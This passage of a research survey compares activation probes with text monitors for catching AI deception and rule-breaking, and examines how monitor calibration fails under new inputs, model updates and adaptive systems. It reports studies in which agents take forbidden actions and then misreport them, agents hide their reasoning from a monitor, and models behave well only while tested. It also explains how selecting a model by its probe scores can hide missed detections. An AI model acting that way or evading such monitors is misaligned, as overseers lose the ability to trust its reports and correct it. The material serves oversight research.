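The ceiling applies only to an observer who has the whole context. If a company hides the model's reasoning or system prompt from an outside auditor, the activations can contain information that the visible conversation lacks. Gao therefore requires researchers to state any such omission when they claim that activations beat text.

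The observer also needs the weights. Suppose a developer has trained one of two versions of a model to keep a secret, and both versions would write the same answer. The answer then gives no evidence of which version wrote it, but the activations might.

Anyone with the text and the weights can reproduce the activations by running the model over the text again, so the activations contain no additional information unless someone interfered with the original computation. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, used reproduced activations for convenience, and their monitors worked almost as well on these as on the originals. They also tested interference by adding a fixed vector, with a randomly chosen positive or negative sign, to the activations during a run of Qwen3-14B. The text contained no information about the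 sign, but trained monitors could identify it from the activations.

### What a limited reader can gain

Real monitors have limited computing power and training data, and most can't run the monitored model. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined information relative to a family V of predictors that an observer is able to use:

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

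H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise, processing X can increase the difference, as decrypting a message does for a reader who can't break the cipher.

The earlier example defined a lie as a mismatch between what a network believes and what it asserts. If all four combinations of those two values are equally common, the values together contain ln 2 = 0.69 nats of information about whether the statement is a lie. A logistic probe given only those values can't achieve a lower log loss than by predicting 50% every time, so its usable information is zero. A hard cut-off can still be right in 75% of cases, because accuracy and log loss measure different things. If a later layer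 computes the mismatch as a single feature, the same kind of probe can use all 0.69 nats.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar difference in reasoning models. They used three methods to predict a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions before it finished reasoning: a probe, a language model that read the reasoning so far, and a forced answer, where they cut the reasoning short and asked the reasoning model to choose. On easy questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, long before the language model that read the reasoning. On difficult science questions, all three methods improved at similar rates for DeepSeek-R1.

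The forced answer uses only the text so far and the model's weights, so its success illustrates the ceiling. The reader was delayed partly because its instructions let it reply that the model hadn't settled on an answer yet, an option meant to stop it from solving the question itself. The experiment therefore measures what the written reasoning discloses, and a strong reader might have worked out more.

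### Which text monitor to compare with

Activation probes often beat simple text classifiers. TF-IDF, a common baseline, describes a text by how often it uses each word or short phrase, and gives rare ones more weight. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compares a TF-IDF baseline with a probe on the internal state of safety classifiers. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probe caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed, while TF-IDF caught 7% to 56%. The probe led by at least 21.6 percentage points in every combination.

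*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports a similar advantage in predicting which agent episodes will fail, so that an operator can stop them early. In one environment, using a probe produced savings of 41.6%, compared with 9.9% for easily computed features of the agent's visible behaviour. Adding those features to the probe did not improve it.

Better text monitors can remove the advantage of using activations. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a linear probe for harmful requests beat TF-IDF by 0.060 AUROC on a difficult test set. But it did no better than classifiers that used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate neural network computes to represent a text's meaning. With 500 training examples per class, the best activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.77 and an embedding classifier had 0.80. A neural network's representation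 of the text helped, but it didn't have to come from the monitored model.

Oldfield and colleagues tested this point more directly. They asked a model who was in the wrong in anecdotes from online forums, and included a hint from the user. Their monitors had to predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer. These monitors were small trainable additions to the model that could read all its stored activations, so they were more powerful than linear probes. Some read activations from the original conversation. Others read activations from an altered copy, but still had to predict what the model had done in the original.

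| Activations from | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| The original conversation | 0.96–0.98 |
| The same words packed into one message | 0.95–0.97 |
| The same conversation with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| A paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 |

The original activations were never more than 0.014 ahead of the best altered version. Most of the monitors' success therefore came from having a capable model process the text, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that GLM's activations revealed false reports written by Gemini. The original run mattered more when paraphrasing the question changed whether the hint altered the model's answer.

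Tools that describe activations in words have also added little. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks used to evaluate these tools, a language model did as well by reading the original input. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. None of the three activation-reading tools they tested led to better predictions than the transcript alone, and the result was the same when OpenAI and Google models made the predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour. But when the edit did change the behaviour, the outputs of one tool, natural-language autoencoders, stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

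The strongest contrary result is in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* by Chan, Yong and Bach (2025). They gave reasoning models harmful requests and used the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be safe. The reasoning often considered both refusing and complying, so a reader had to guess which the model would do. For one model, a linear probe had an F1 score of 69, compared with 52 for the best text monitor in the main comparison. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of cases found, and 100 is perfect.) The probe also beat human readers and GPT-4.1 in a smaller test.

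The advantage was less consistent on other models. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe again had the highest F1, but a text classifier ranked the cases better, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 61 against the probe's 54. A probe's advantage over text therefore depends on the text monitor, the model and the measure.

### Tasks that differ in one fact

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) designed a stricter comparison in *The Agent Knew*. They gave AI agents simulated office tasks based on 24 templates, each in two versions that differed in one fact. In one task, an agent has to reduce a company's monthly cloud bill from $8,240 to under $5,000. It could do this by stopping one group of servers, which would save $3,400. When the agent looks up the servers, it learns that another team has reserved them and nobody may stop them. Some agents stop them anyway, and some of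 those then misreport what they did. In the other version, that fact is changed so that the agent may stop the servers.

No monitor can tell the two versions apart until the decisive fact appears. Both start with the same task, tools and random seed, so the agent's first action and its result have the same distribution in both. The same argument applies to each later step before the fact appears. The activations are a function of this shared context, so their distribution is also the same, and the total variation distance described in the previous section is zero. Measured AUROCs for violations committed before the agent had seen the fact were 0.48 to 0.51.

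The design is easy to spoil. Fayyazi and colleagues found that they could recover plain random seeds from the activations, so they scrambled the seeds and balanced them across the two versions. The bound also covers only whether an action is authorised, so a monitor might still predict early on that the agent will stop the servers, whether or not it has permission.

The activation monitor was a linear readout that averaged scores from five layers. The researchers compared it with a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same task and with a language model that had no special training and read the agent's history and reasoning. They fitted the readout and the classifier on separate data, froze them and tested them on new episodes from four open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. They calculated AUROC within each combination of model and template, so a monitor couldn't score well just by recognising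 the task.

| Violations compared with | Readout | TF-IDF | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a violation, just after the fact appears | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Other actions by agents that did not violate | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| The same action when authorised | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Both kinds of action together | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

The last three rows use readings taken after the agent reasons but before it writes the command. The language model judged only about a third of the cases in the first row and 8% of those in the last, so the differences below cover only the cases that both monitors scored.

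Just after the fact appeared, the readout scored 0.034 higher than TF-IDF and 0.065 higher than the language model. Both results passed preregistered tests, meaning that the researchers had fixed the analysis before collecting the data. But an AUROC of 0.58 is weak. If the scores followed the normal curves of the running example, a monitor with that AUROC would catch only about 2% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate. The language model also reached its reasoning limit in 48% of these cases and had to answer immediately. In the cases where it finished reasoning, the readout's lead was larger, at 0.69 against 0.53.

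The text monitors caught up as the agent wrote out its plan. Two actions before the violation, TF-IDF led the readout by 0.714 to 0.660, and one action before, their scores were close. The readout was accurate by the time of the violation, but it failed both preregistered comparisons over all actions. It led TF-IDF by 0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.021) and trailed the language model by 0.022.

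Both text monitors did better than the readout at telling an unauthorised action from the same action when authorised, because the context states the permission or prohibition. TF-IDF probably also benefited from training on the same 24 templates, where the decisive facts are likely to have similar wording. The readout's main advantage at this point is speed. A call to the language model took 33 seconds, while the readout scored an action in less than a tenth of a second, even with an extra pass through the model.

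### Forecasting the false report

Fayyazi and colleagues also tried to predict, just before the agent wrote its final report, whether the report would misrepresent the agent's actions. In some episodes, they told the agent that a monitor would flag any reasoning about permissions, and told it to keep to technical steps.

| Episodes | Readout | TF-IDF | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.654 |
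| Told to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |
| All variants | 0.715 | 0.786 | 0.656 |

Over all variants, the readout scored 0.059 higher than the language model, but this lead did not pass its preregistered test. Another preregistered test measured whether adding activations improved the text classifier. The combination did not pass, scoring 0.040 lower than text alone, with a confidence interval from −0.098 to 0.018.

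Under pressure, the preregistered comparison with the language model did pass, with a lead of 0.157 and a wide confidence interval (0.007 to 0.283). The lead over TF-IDF was 0.031, which was too uncertain to count. A more elaborate readout beat TF-IDF by 0.093 on three of the four models, but that comparison was not preregistered and included only 32 false reports.

The readout's lead grew under pressure because the readout did better, while the language model's AUROC barely changed. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that a monitor that depends on reasoning does worse when that reasoning is hidden. The researchers do not establish why the readout improved, though pressure may have changed which kinds of false report the agents wrote. For the violations themselves, the language model flagged more of the violating turns under pressure (96%) than the readout did (85%).

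The language model's AUROC also made it look more useful than it was. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on 10% of honest episodes, the more elaborate readout caught 60% of false reports, TF-IDF caught 55%, and the language model caught 11%, barely more than the 10% that random alarms would catch. These figures pool 65 false reports from three models, and the thresholds were set on the test episodes. The language model was the only one of the three methods that had not learned from labelled examples. The comparison with TF-IDF is therefore a fairer test of what activations add to text, and it showed only a small difference.

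### An intention, a belief or a topic

Even when a probe beats every text monitor in a study, it is unclear what the probe has detected. Gao holds that such a result shows the probe predicts better than those particular monitors, but is not evidence of privileged information or hidden intent. A deception probe might respond to an intention to deceive, a belief about the situation, or only the topic of deception.

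Topic is the easiest explanation to rule out. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF does well on some safety benchmarks because the same telltale words appear in the training and test data. Its performance drops when researchers hold out those words or match the vocabulary of the two classes. If a probe still works on the matched data, the words alone can't explain its success.

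The paired tasks also match the action, so a readout that separates an unauthorised server stop from an authorised one can't be relying on the topic or the type of action. But this comparison can't isolate an intention either, because the agent means to stop the servers in both versions. The readout must be responding to the fact that determines whether the stop is authorised, or to the agent's belief about that fact.

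The comparison made just after the fact appears is a better test of intention, because all the agents have read that the action is forbidden but they differ in what they do later. The AUROC was only 0.58. This could mean that the readout missed an intention, or that the agent hadn't formed one yet. The agent's later choices depend partly on random sampling, which can't be predicted from the text or the activations.

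The readout predicted false reports mainly when the agent had asked for permission after acting, as if the action were still pending. For false reports without such a request, the AUROC was 0.56. The readout may therefore have been detecting the request, which is visible in the transcript and often precedes a false report.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study of seven kinds of lie in which every detector did worst on lies that the transcript alone could not reveal. If activations regularly showed intentions clearly, we would expect probes to help most with those lies.

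Fayyazi and colleagues argue that their readout detects the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. They retrained it eight times, leaving out a different family of rules each time, and tested it on the omitted family. Its AUROC for separating unauthorised from authorised actions was 0.81, compared with 0.90 when training covered every family. This is still well above chance, but the drop exceeded the preregistered margin of 0.05. For rules about budgets and service limits, the AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64, so the readout seems to represent something closer to permission than to rule-breaking in general.

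The researchers also tested the readout on AgentDojo, using malicious instructions signed in the user's name, which the agents appeared to accept as genuine. At a threshold that flagged 10% of benign actions, the readout flagged 7% of one model's malicious actions and 9% of another's. A detector of belief should give this result when the agent believes it has permission, but a readout that failed to transfer to a new benchmark would give it too. After the researchers refitted the readout on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it separated malicious actions from others that used the same tool with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, so the activations did contain a usable signal.

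To tell whether a probe detects a model's belief or the text that caused it, researchers need cases in which the two disagree, or agents that knowingly break a rule in many unfamiliar settings. Fayyazi and colleagues looked for knowing violations in a customer-service benchmark. They gave three open models the histories of other agents, each cut off just before a rule-breaking action, and the models took the action in 40%, 15% and 6% of cases. But when the history also included a check that had returned "not allowed", two of the models never took the action in 99 cases and the third took it once. That left too few knowing violations to run the planned test.

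## When the calibration stops holding

Whether a monitor reads activations or text, its threshold limits false alarms only while benign cases keep scoring as they did during calibration. Small changes in those scores can push the false-positive rate above the limit. In the running example, a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If benign scores rise by half a standard deviation, the rate becomes 3.4%. If their average stays the same but their standard deviation grows by half, it becomes 6%.

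| Original false-positive rate | Benign scores rise by 0.5 | Spread grows by half | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.7% | 19.6% | 30.1% |
| 5% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 22.3% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.2% |

Strict thresholds are the most fragile. Both changes together triple the false alarms if the original false-alarm rate was 10%, but multiply them by 42 if it was 0.1%.

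Scores can also fall. If every score, benign or bad, dropped by 0.5, the threshold of 2.33 would flag only 0.24% of benign steps, and detection would fall from 9.2% to 3.4%. The AUROC would stay at 0.76, because the cases would still rank in the same order. The operator would see fewer false alarms and no obvious sign of a problem.

Scores can change because users send new kinds of input, because the developer updates the model, or because the system reacts to being monitored. Each cause needs a different response.

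### New kinds of input

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors, including a linear probe, on four chat models. They set each threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts written by real users. The probe flagged 12% to 20% of the harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 15% to 26% of those from WildChat. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could plausibly have raised the false-alarm rate to about 9%, but not to 12% or more.

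This happened partly because Dolly had also supplied 300 of the 800 benign examples in the probe's training set. The calibration prompts were not among those examples, but similar prompts scored unusually low, so the threshold was too low for other kinds of prompts. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts transferred better to the other, though still imperfectly.

Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought the false-positive rate back to 3–5%. The average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak then fell from 77–95% to 40–71%, depending on the model. The higher detection rates had depended on more false alarms than the operator had agreed to accept.

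Gao's AgentDojo test and Kramár and colleagues' tests on long prompts also applied an unchanged probe to changed inputs. In Gao's test, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave up to 20%.

### An updated model

A model update can have the same effect even when the inputs are identical, because the new version computes different activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts on one version of an open model, set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, and applied both unchanged to a later version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 such comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

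The largest rise in false alarms, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. Detection also rose, from 40% to 79%. The one large fall, between two releases of Mistral-7B-Instruct, was more dangerous. False alarms almost disappeared, but detection dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 comparisons, so an operator who checked only the AUROC would have missed all of these failures.

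Eight of the ten rises came from a group of nine comparisons, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-following version. Few operators would make that change while a monitor is running. The other nine comparisons mostly started from an instruction-following model, and three of their thresholds moved that far. Shire and Kim warn that the two groups also differed in how the model received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

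The arithmetic from the running example describes these failures fairly well. For 63 combinations of update and layer, Shire and Kim predicted the change in false alarms from the new mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. Their predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90% of cases, compared with 73% when they used the mean alone.

Even a short round of extra training can shift the probe scores. After 25 training steps, the worst layer's false-positive rate was 1.6 times its target with general instruction data and 21 times its target with a safety dataset. Developers may therefore need to recalibrate a model's safety probes after safety training.

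The operator can repair the calibration with little work by running stored benign prompts through the new version and resetting the threshold from their scores. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons in the first group. Resetting the threshold can't restore lost detection, though. On the updated Mistral model, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the corrected threshold, down from 40% before the update. The repair also works only if the stored prompts still resemble what users send, so it doesn't correct for new kinds of input.

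### More bad episodes or a worse sensor

As in the earlier example of hallucinations across a whole service, a rise in the alarm rate is ambiguous, because the rate depends on three unknown quantities:

alarm rate = πd + (1 − π)f

where π is again the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Take the earlier probe with 95% detection, 1% false alarms and one bad episode in 10,000. Its alarm rate is 1.009%. If the rate rises to 1.5%, bad episodes may have become 53 times as common. Or f may have risen to 1.49%, which would take a rise in benign scores of only 0.15 standard deviations.

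A probe can also stop working while its alarm rate stays almost the same. If it could no longer detect true cases, the rate would fall only from 1.009% to 1.000%, because nearly all its alarms were already false.

Reviewing a sample of the alarms partly resolves the ambiguity. About 34 of every 100 alarms will be real if bad episodes have become more common, but fewer than one in 100 will be if the sensor has deteriorated. But reviewing alarms can reveal only πd, the rate at which the monitor catches bad episodes. The same πd could mean that bad episodes are rare and the probe catches most of them, or that they are common and it misses most of them. To tell which, the operator also has to audit episodes that raised no alarm, which reveals the rate of misses, π(1 − d).

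Misses are expensive to find when bad episodes are rare. The next table assumes that the auditor recognises every bad episode.

| Bad episodes among those without an alarm | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one | Audits to find ten on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | about 599,000 | 2 million |

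The last row is the example above, where the probe misses five episodes in a million. An operator willing to accept a weaker conclusion would need about 31,500 audits with no misses to show, with 95% confidence, that the probe misses no more bad episodes than it catches.

The auditor's own errors can matter more than the sample size. If an auditor wrongly labelled one benign episode in 1,000 as bad, a million audits would produce about 1,000 false findings and five real ones. Audits are therefore better suited to detecting false reports, which an auditor can settle by checking a record, than to detecting strategic deception.

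### Choosing what to audit

An operator can find more bad steps with the same number of audits by concentrating on steps that almost raised an alarm. In the running example, scores between 1.28 and 2.33 account for 9% of benign steps but 30% of bad ones. An operator might audit 10% of the steps in that range and 1% of those below it. Each bad step found in the range then counts as ten, and each one found below it counts as a hundred, because it also represents the unaudited steps like it. This method, called inverse probability weighting, gives an unbiased estimate of the number of bad steps as long as every step has some chance of an audit.

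*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for training, in which a judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the others. It notes that the judged answers are not a representative sample, so such weights are necessary.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted audits to adjust the threshold. An expert reviews every decision whose confidence score is below the threshold and spot-checks the rest with probability γ. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold, so the expert reviews more decisions, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. The spot-check adjustment includes a factor of 1/γ to account for errors in decisions that nobody checked.

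The aim is to keep the share of errors that escape review close to a target α. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where η is the size of the adjustments and n is the expected number of errors. The proof makes no assumption about how the decisions arise, and they may even respond to earlier audits. It does assume that the expert is always right. With η and γ both at 5%, the bound is 40/n, so bringing the share within one percentage point of the target takes 4,000 errors. At one error per 10,000 decisions, that means 40 million decisions. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may be weak when errors are rare.

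### A control chart for forecasts

If an operator treats scores as probabilities, audited outcomes can show when the probabilities stop being accurate. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, apply a CUSUM to this problem. Their chart compares each forecast p with an adjusted forecast:

g = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here δ multiplies the odds, and γ (not the spot-check probability) makes the forecasts more or less extreme. The operator chooses which error to look for, such as δ = 2 for events whose true odds are twice the forecast odds. At each step, the chart adds to its total the log likelihood ratio of the outcome under the adjusted and original forecasts. With δ = 2, a forecast of 20% becomes 33%. If the event happens, the total rises by ln(0.33/0.20) = 0.51, and if it doesn't, the total falls by 0.18.

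At each step, the computer simulates thousands of outcomes, assuming the forecasts are correct, and sets the alarm limit so that the chance of a false alarm at that step, given none so far, is a chosen value. With a chance of 0.5%, false alarms should be about 200 steps apart, and in simulations the average was 205 to 234. When the forecasts were off by a factor of two in δ or γ, the kind of error the chart was designed to detect, the alarm came after 14 to 43 steps on average.

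Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on a neural network that distinguished vehicles from animals in photographs. They trained and recalibrated the network without any birds or planes, then introduced both at the 3,501st monitored image. The chart raised an alarm at image 3,533, although its chance of a false alarm was only one in 100,000 per image. But two of the four charts, which were each designed to detect a different kind of error, never raised an alarm.

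Like the alarm rate, a probe's chart can't on its own distinguish a change in how common bad episodes are from a shift in the probe's scores. If the odds of bad episodes double and the probe stays the same, Bayes' rule doubles the correct odds for every forecast, so δ = 2. In the running example, a drop of 0.69 in every score would have the same effect. The audited outcomes can distinguish the two cases, because the share of bad episodes rises only in the first.

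The chart needs an outcome for every forecast it uses. Getting these outcomes is realistic for wrong answers or failed tasks, which are common and easy to verify. But if only one episode in 10,000 is bad, 10,000 audits will find about one bad episode, and another 10,000 will find about two after the odds of a bad episode double.

### Betting on a change

A monitor can also look for changes in the inputs or outputs themselves, without labels. The difficulty is deciding what to measure, because nobody knows in advance how the traffic will change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor keep revising its guess. At each step, it

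1. uses past data to choose a function f that should be larger after the suspected change
2. applies f to the new item and subtracts the average of f over a fixed set of calibration items from before the change, which gives the return r
3. updates its wealth by the rule M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λr), where λ is the size of the bet
4. raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α.

Suppose the wealth is 9, λ is 0.5 and f is the probability that a text comes from after the change. If f is 0.9 for the new text and averages 0.5 over the calibration texts, the return is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the wealth becomes (9 + 1) × (1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 12.

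The monitor receives one new unit of money at every step. If nothing has changed, its bets gain nothing on average, so its expected wealth when it stops equals the expected number of steps. It stops and raises an alarm only when its wealth is at least 1/α, so false alarms are at least 1/α steps apart on average. This guarantee holds exactly if the monitor knows the true average of f before the change. With a finite calibration set, it holds only in the limit as the set grows, but in simulations 30 items were enough. The proof also requires independent items, and the monitor must choose f before seeing the new item and without using the calibration set.

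Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of choosing f. One trains a classifier on embeddings, and another has a language model propose yes-or-no questions about the texts. In a stream of restaurant reviews, they raised the share that mentioned ambience from 52% to 88%. The question-based monitor learned to use questions about ambience and detected the change faster than monitors with fixed measures, including one that used a written description of the true change. The only faster method was given the average embeddings before and after the change.

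They also monitored clinicians' edits to medical notes drafted by an AI system, before and after the supplier updated its model. All the adaptive monitors were faster than the fixed ones. In one stream, the share of notes from which clinicians removed unnecessary or irrelevant content fell from 91% to 68%, which matched rheumatologists' reports that the drafts had improved.

That example also shows the method's main limit, because a change in the traffic isn't necessarily a problem. Shire and Kim tried a standard test for any change in a probe's benign scores. It flagged 97% of the cases where an update had at least doubled or halved the false-positive rate, but also 46% of the others. Counting how many stored benign prompts crossed the threshold flagged 94% and 11%, respectively. A general test for change can therefore prompt a check of the threshold, but it is a poor substitute for one.

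### Systems that react to monitoring

A system that reacts to the monitor can behave well for as long as someone is checking, whereas new inputs and model updates don't depend on what the monitor does. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) calculates how much a finite test can guarantee about such a system.

Suppose an evaluator watches a system carry out tasks, certifies it once the evidence is good enough, and then stops watching. An adversary with access to the system does nothing until certification and then causes harmful events with probability v per task, compared with p for an untouched system. If an untouched system has at least a 1 − γ chance of passing, where γ is now the chance of failing the test, the expected number of extra harmful events over the next H tasks is at least

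H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

With H = 1,000, v = 50%, p = 1% and a 95% chance of passing, this gives about 465 extra events. A longer or stricter test doesn't help unless it also fails more untouched systems, because the two systems' observations have identical distributions before certification and no test can tell them apart.

The certificate can still be valid for the test period. Singh uses a likelihood ratio and Ville's inequality to limit the chance of certifying a system whose probability of a harmful event, given everything so far, stayed above a stated level throughout. The tasks don't have to be independent, but the guarantee covers only the tasks that the evaluator watched.

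The same reasoning applies to a model that behaves well only when tested, provided nothing the evaluator observes reveals this. Reading the model's activations might reveal it if the model's plans leave a trace there. Reading activations wouldn't help against an outside attacker who had not yet acted.

Singh proposes instead to keep monitoring the system after certification and to stop it permanently if harmful events become too frequent. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable rate. After each task, the monitor computes the likelihood ratio between a higher rate and p₀, averages it over many higher rates, and stops the system if the average reaches 1/α. If the probability of a harmful event, given the history so far, never exceeds p₀, the chance of a false alarm during the whole deployment is at most α, however strongly the tasks depend on one another.

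A second guarantee applies even to an adversary who can see the monitor's calculations. Over a deployment of at least eight tasks, the number of events before the system stops can exceed p₀ times the number of tasks by at most

√(½H × (ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀))) + 1

For p₀ = 5% and α = 1%, the bound allows about 91 extra events in 1,000 tasks and 306 in 10,000, or only about 3.4 times as many for ten times the tasks. For rare events, the bound is too loose to be useful. With p₀ at one in 10,000, it allows about 3,500 extra events in 10,000 tasks, when only one event is expected.

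In a live test, Singh gave an adversarial controller the monitor's rule and current value. Over deployments of up to 24 AgentDojo tasks, security violations averaged 12.00 without the monitor and 3.81 with it. The monitor raised no alarms in 48 runs without an attack. Much of the reduction in violations came from stopping early, since the average monitored deployment completed only 12.21 tasks, but violations per completed task also fell, from 50% to 31%.

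These guarantees hold only if someone reliably observes the harmful events. An operator could instead count a probe's alarms as events and set p₀ above the false-positive rate. The formula would then limit the number of extra alarms, but not the number of bad episodes the probe misses.

Training gives a system a more direct way to adapt, because a model trained against a probe can come to score as benign on it. The practical response is to keep the probe's scores out of training entirely, including the reward and the rules for selecting training examples. But developers also act on monitoring results. If a team builds 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms, the probe has influenced the result even though its scores were never used in training. That version's low alarm rate may partly reflect missed detections instead of better behaviour, and it is no longer independent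 evidence. A team can hold back a second probe and use it only once, after choosing a version, but if it rejects that version and tries again, the second probe also becomes part of the selection.
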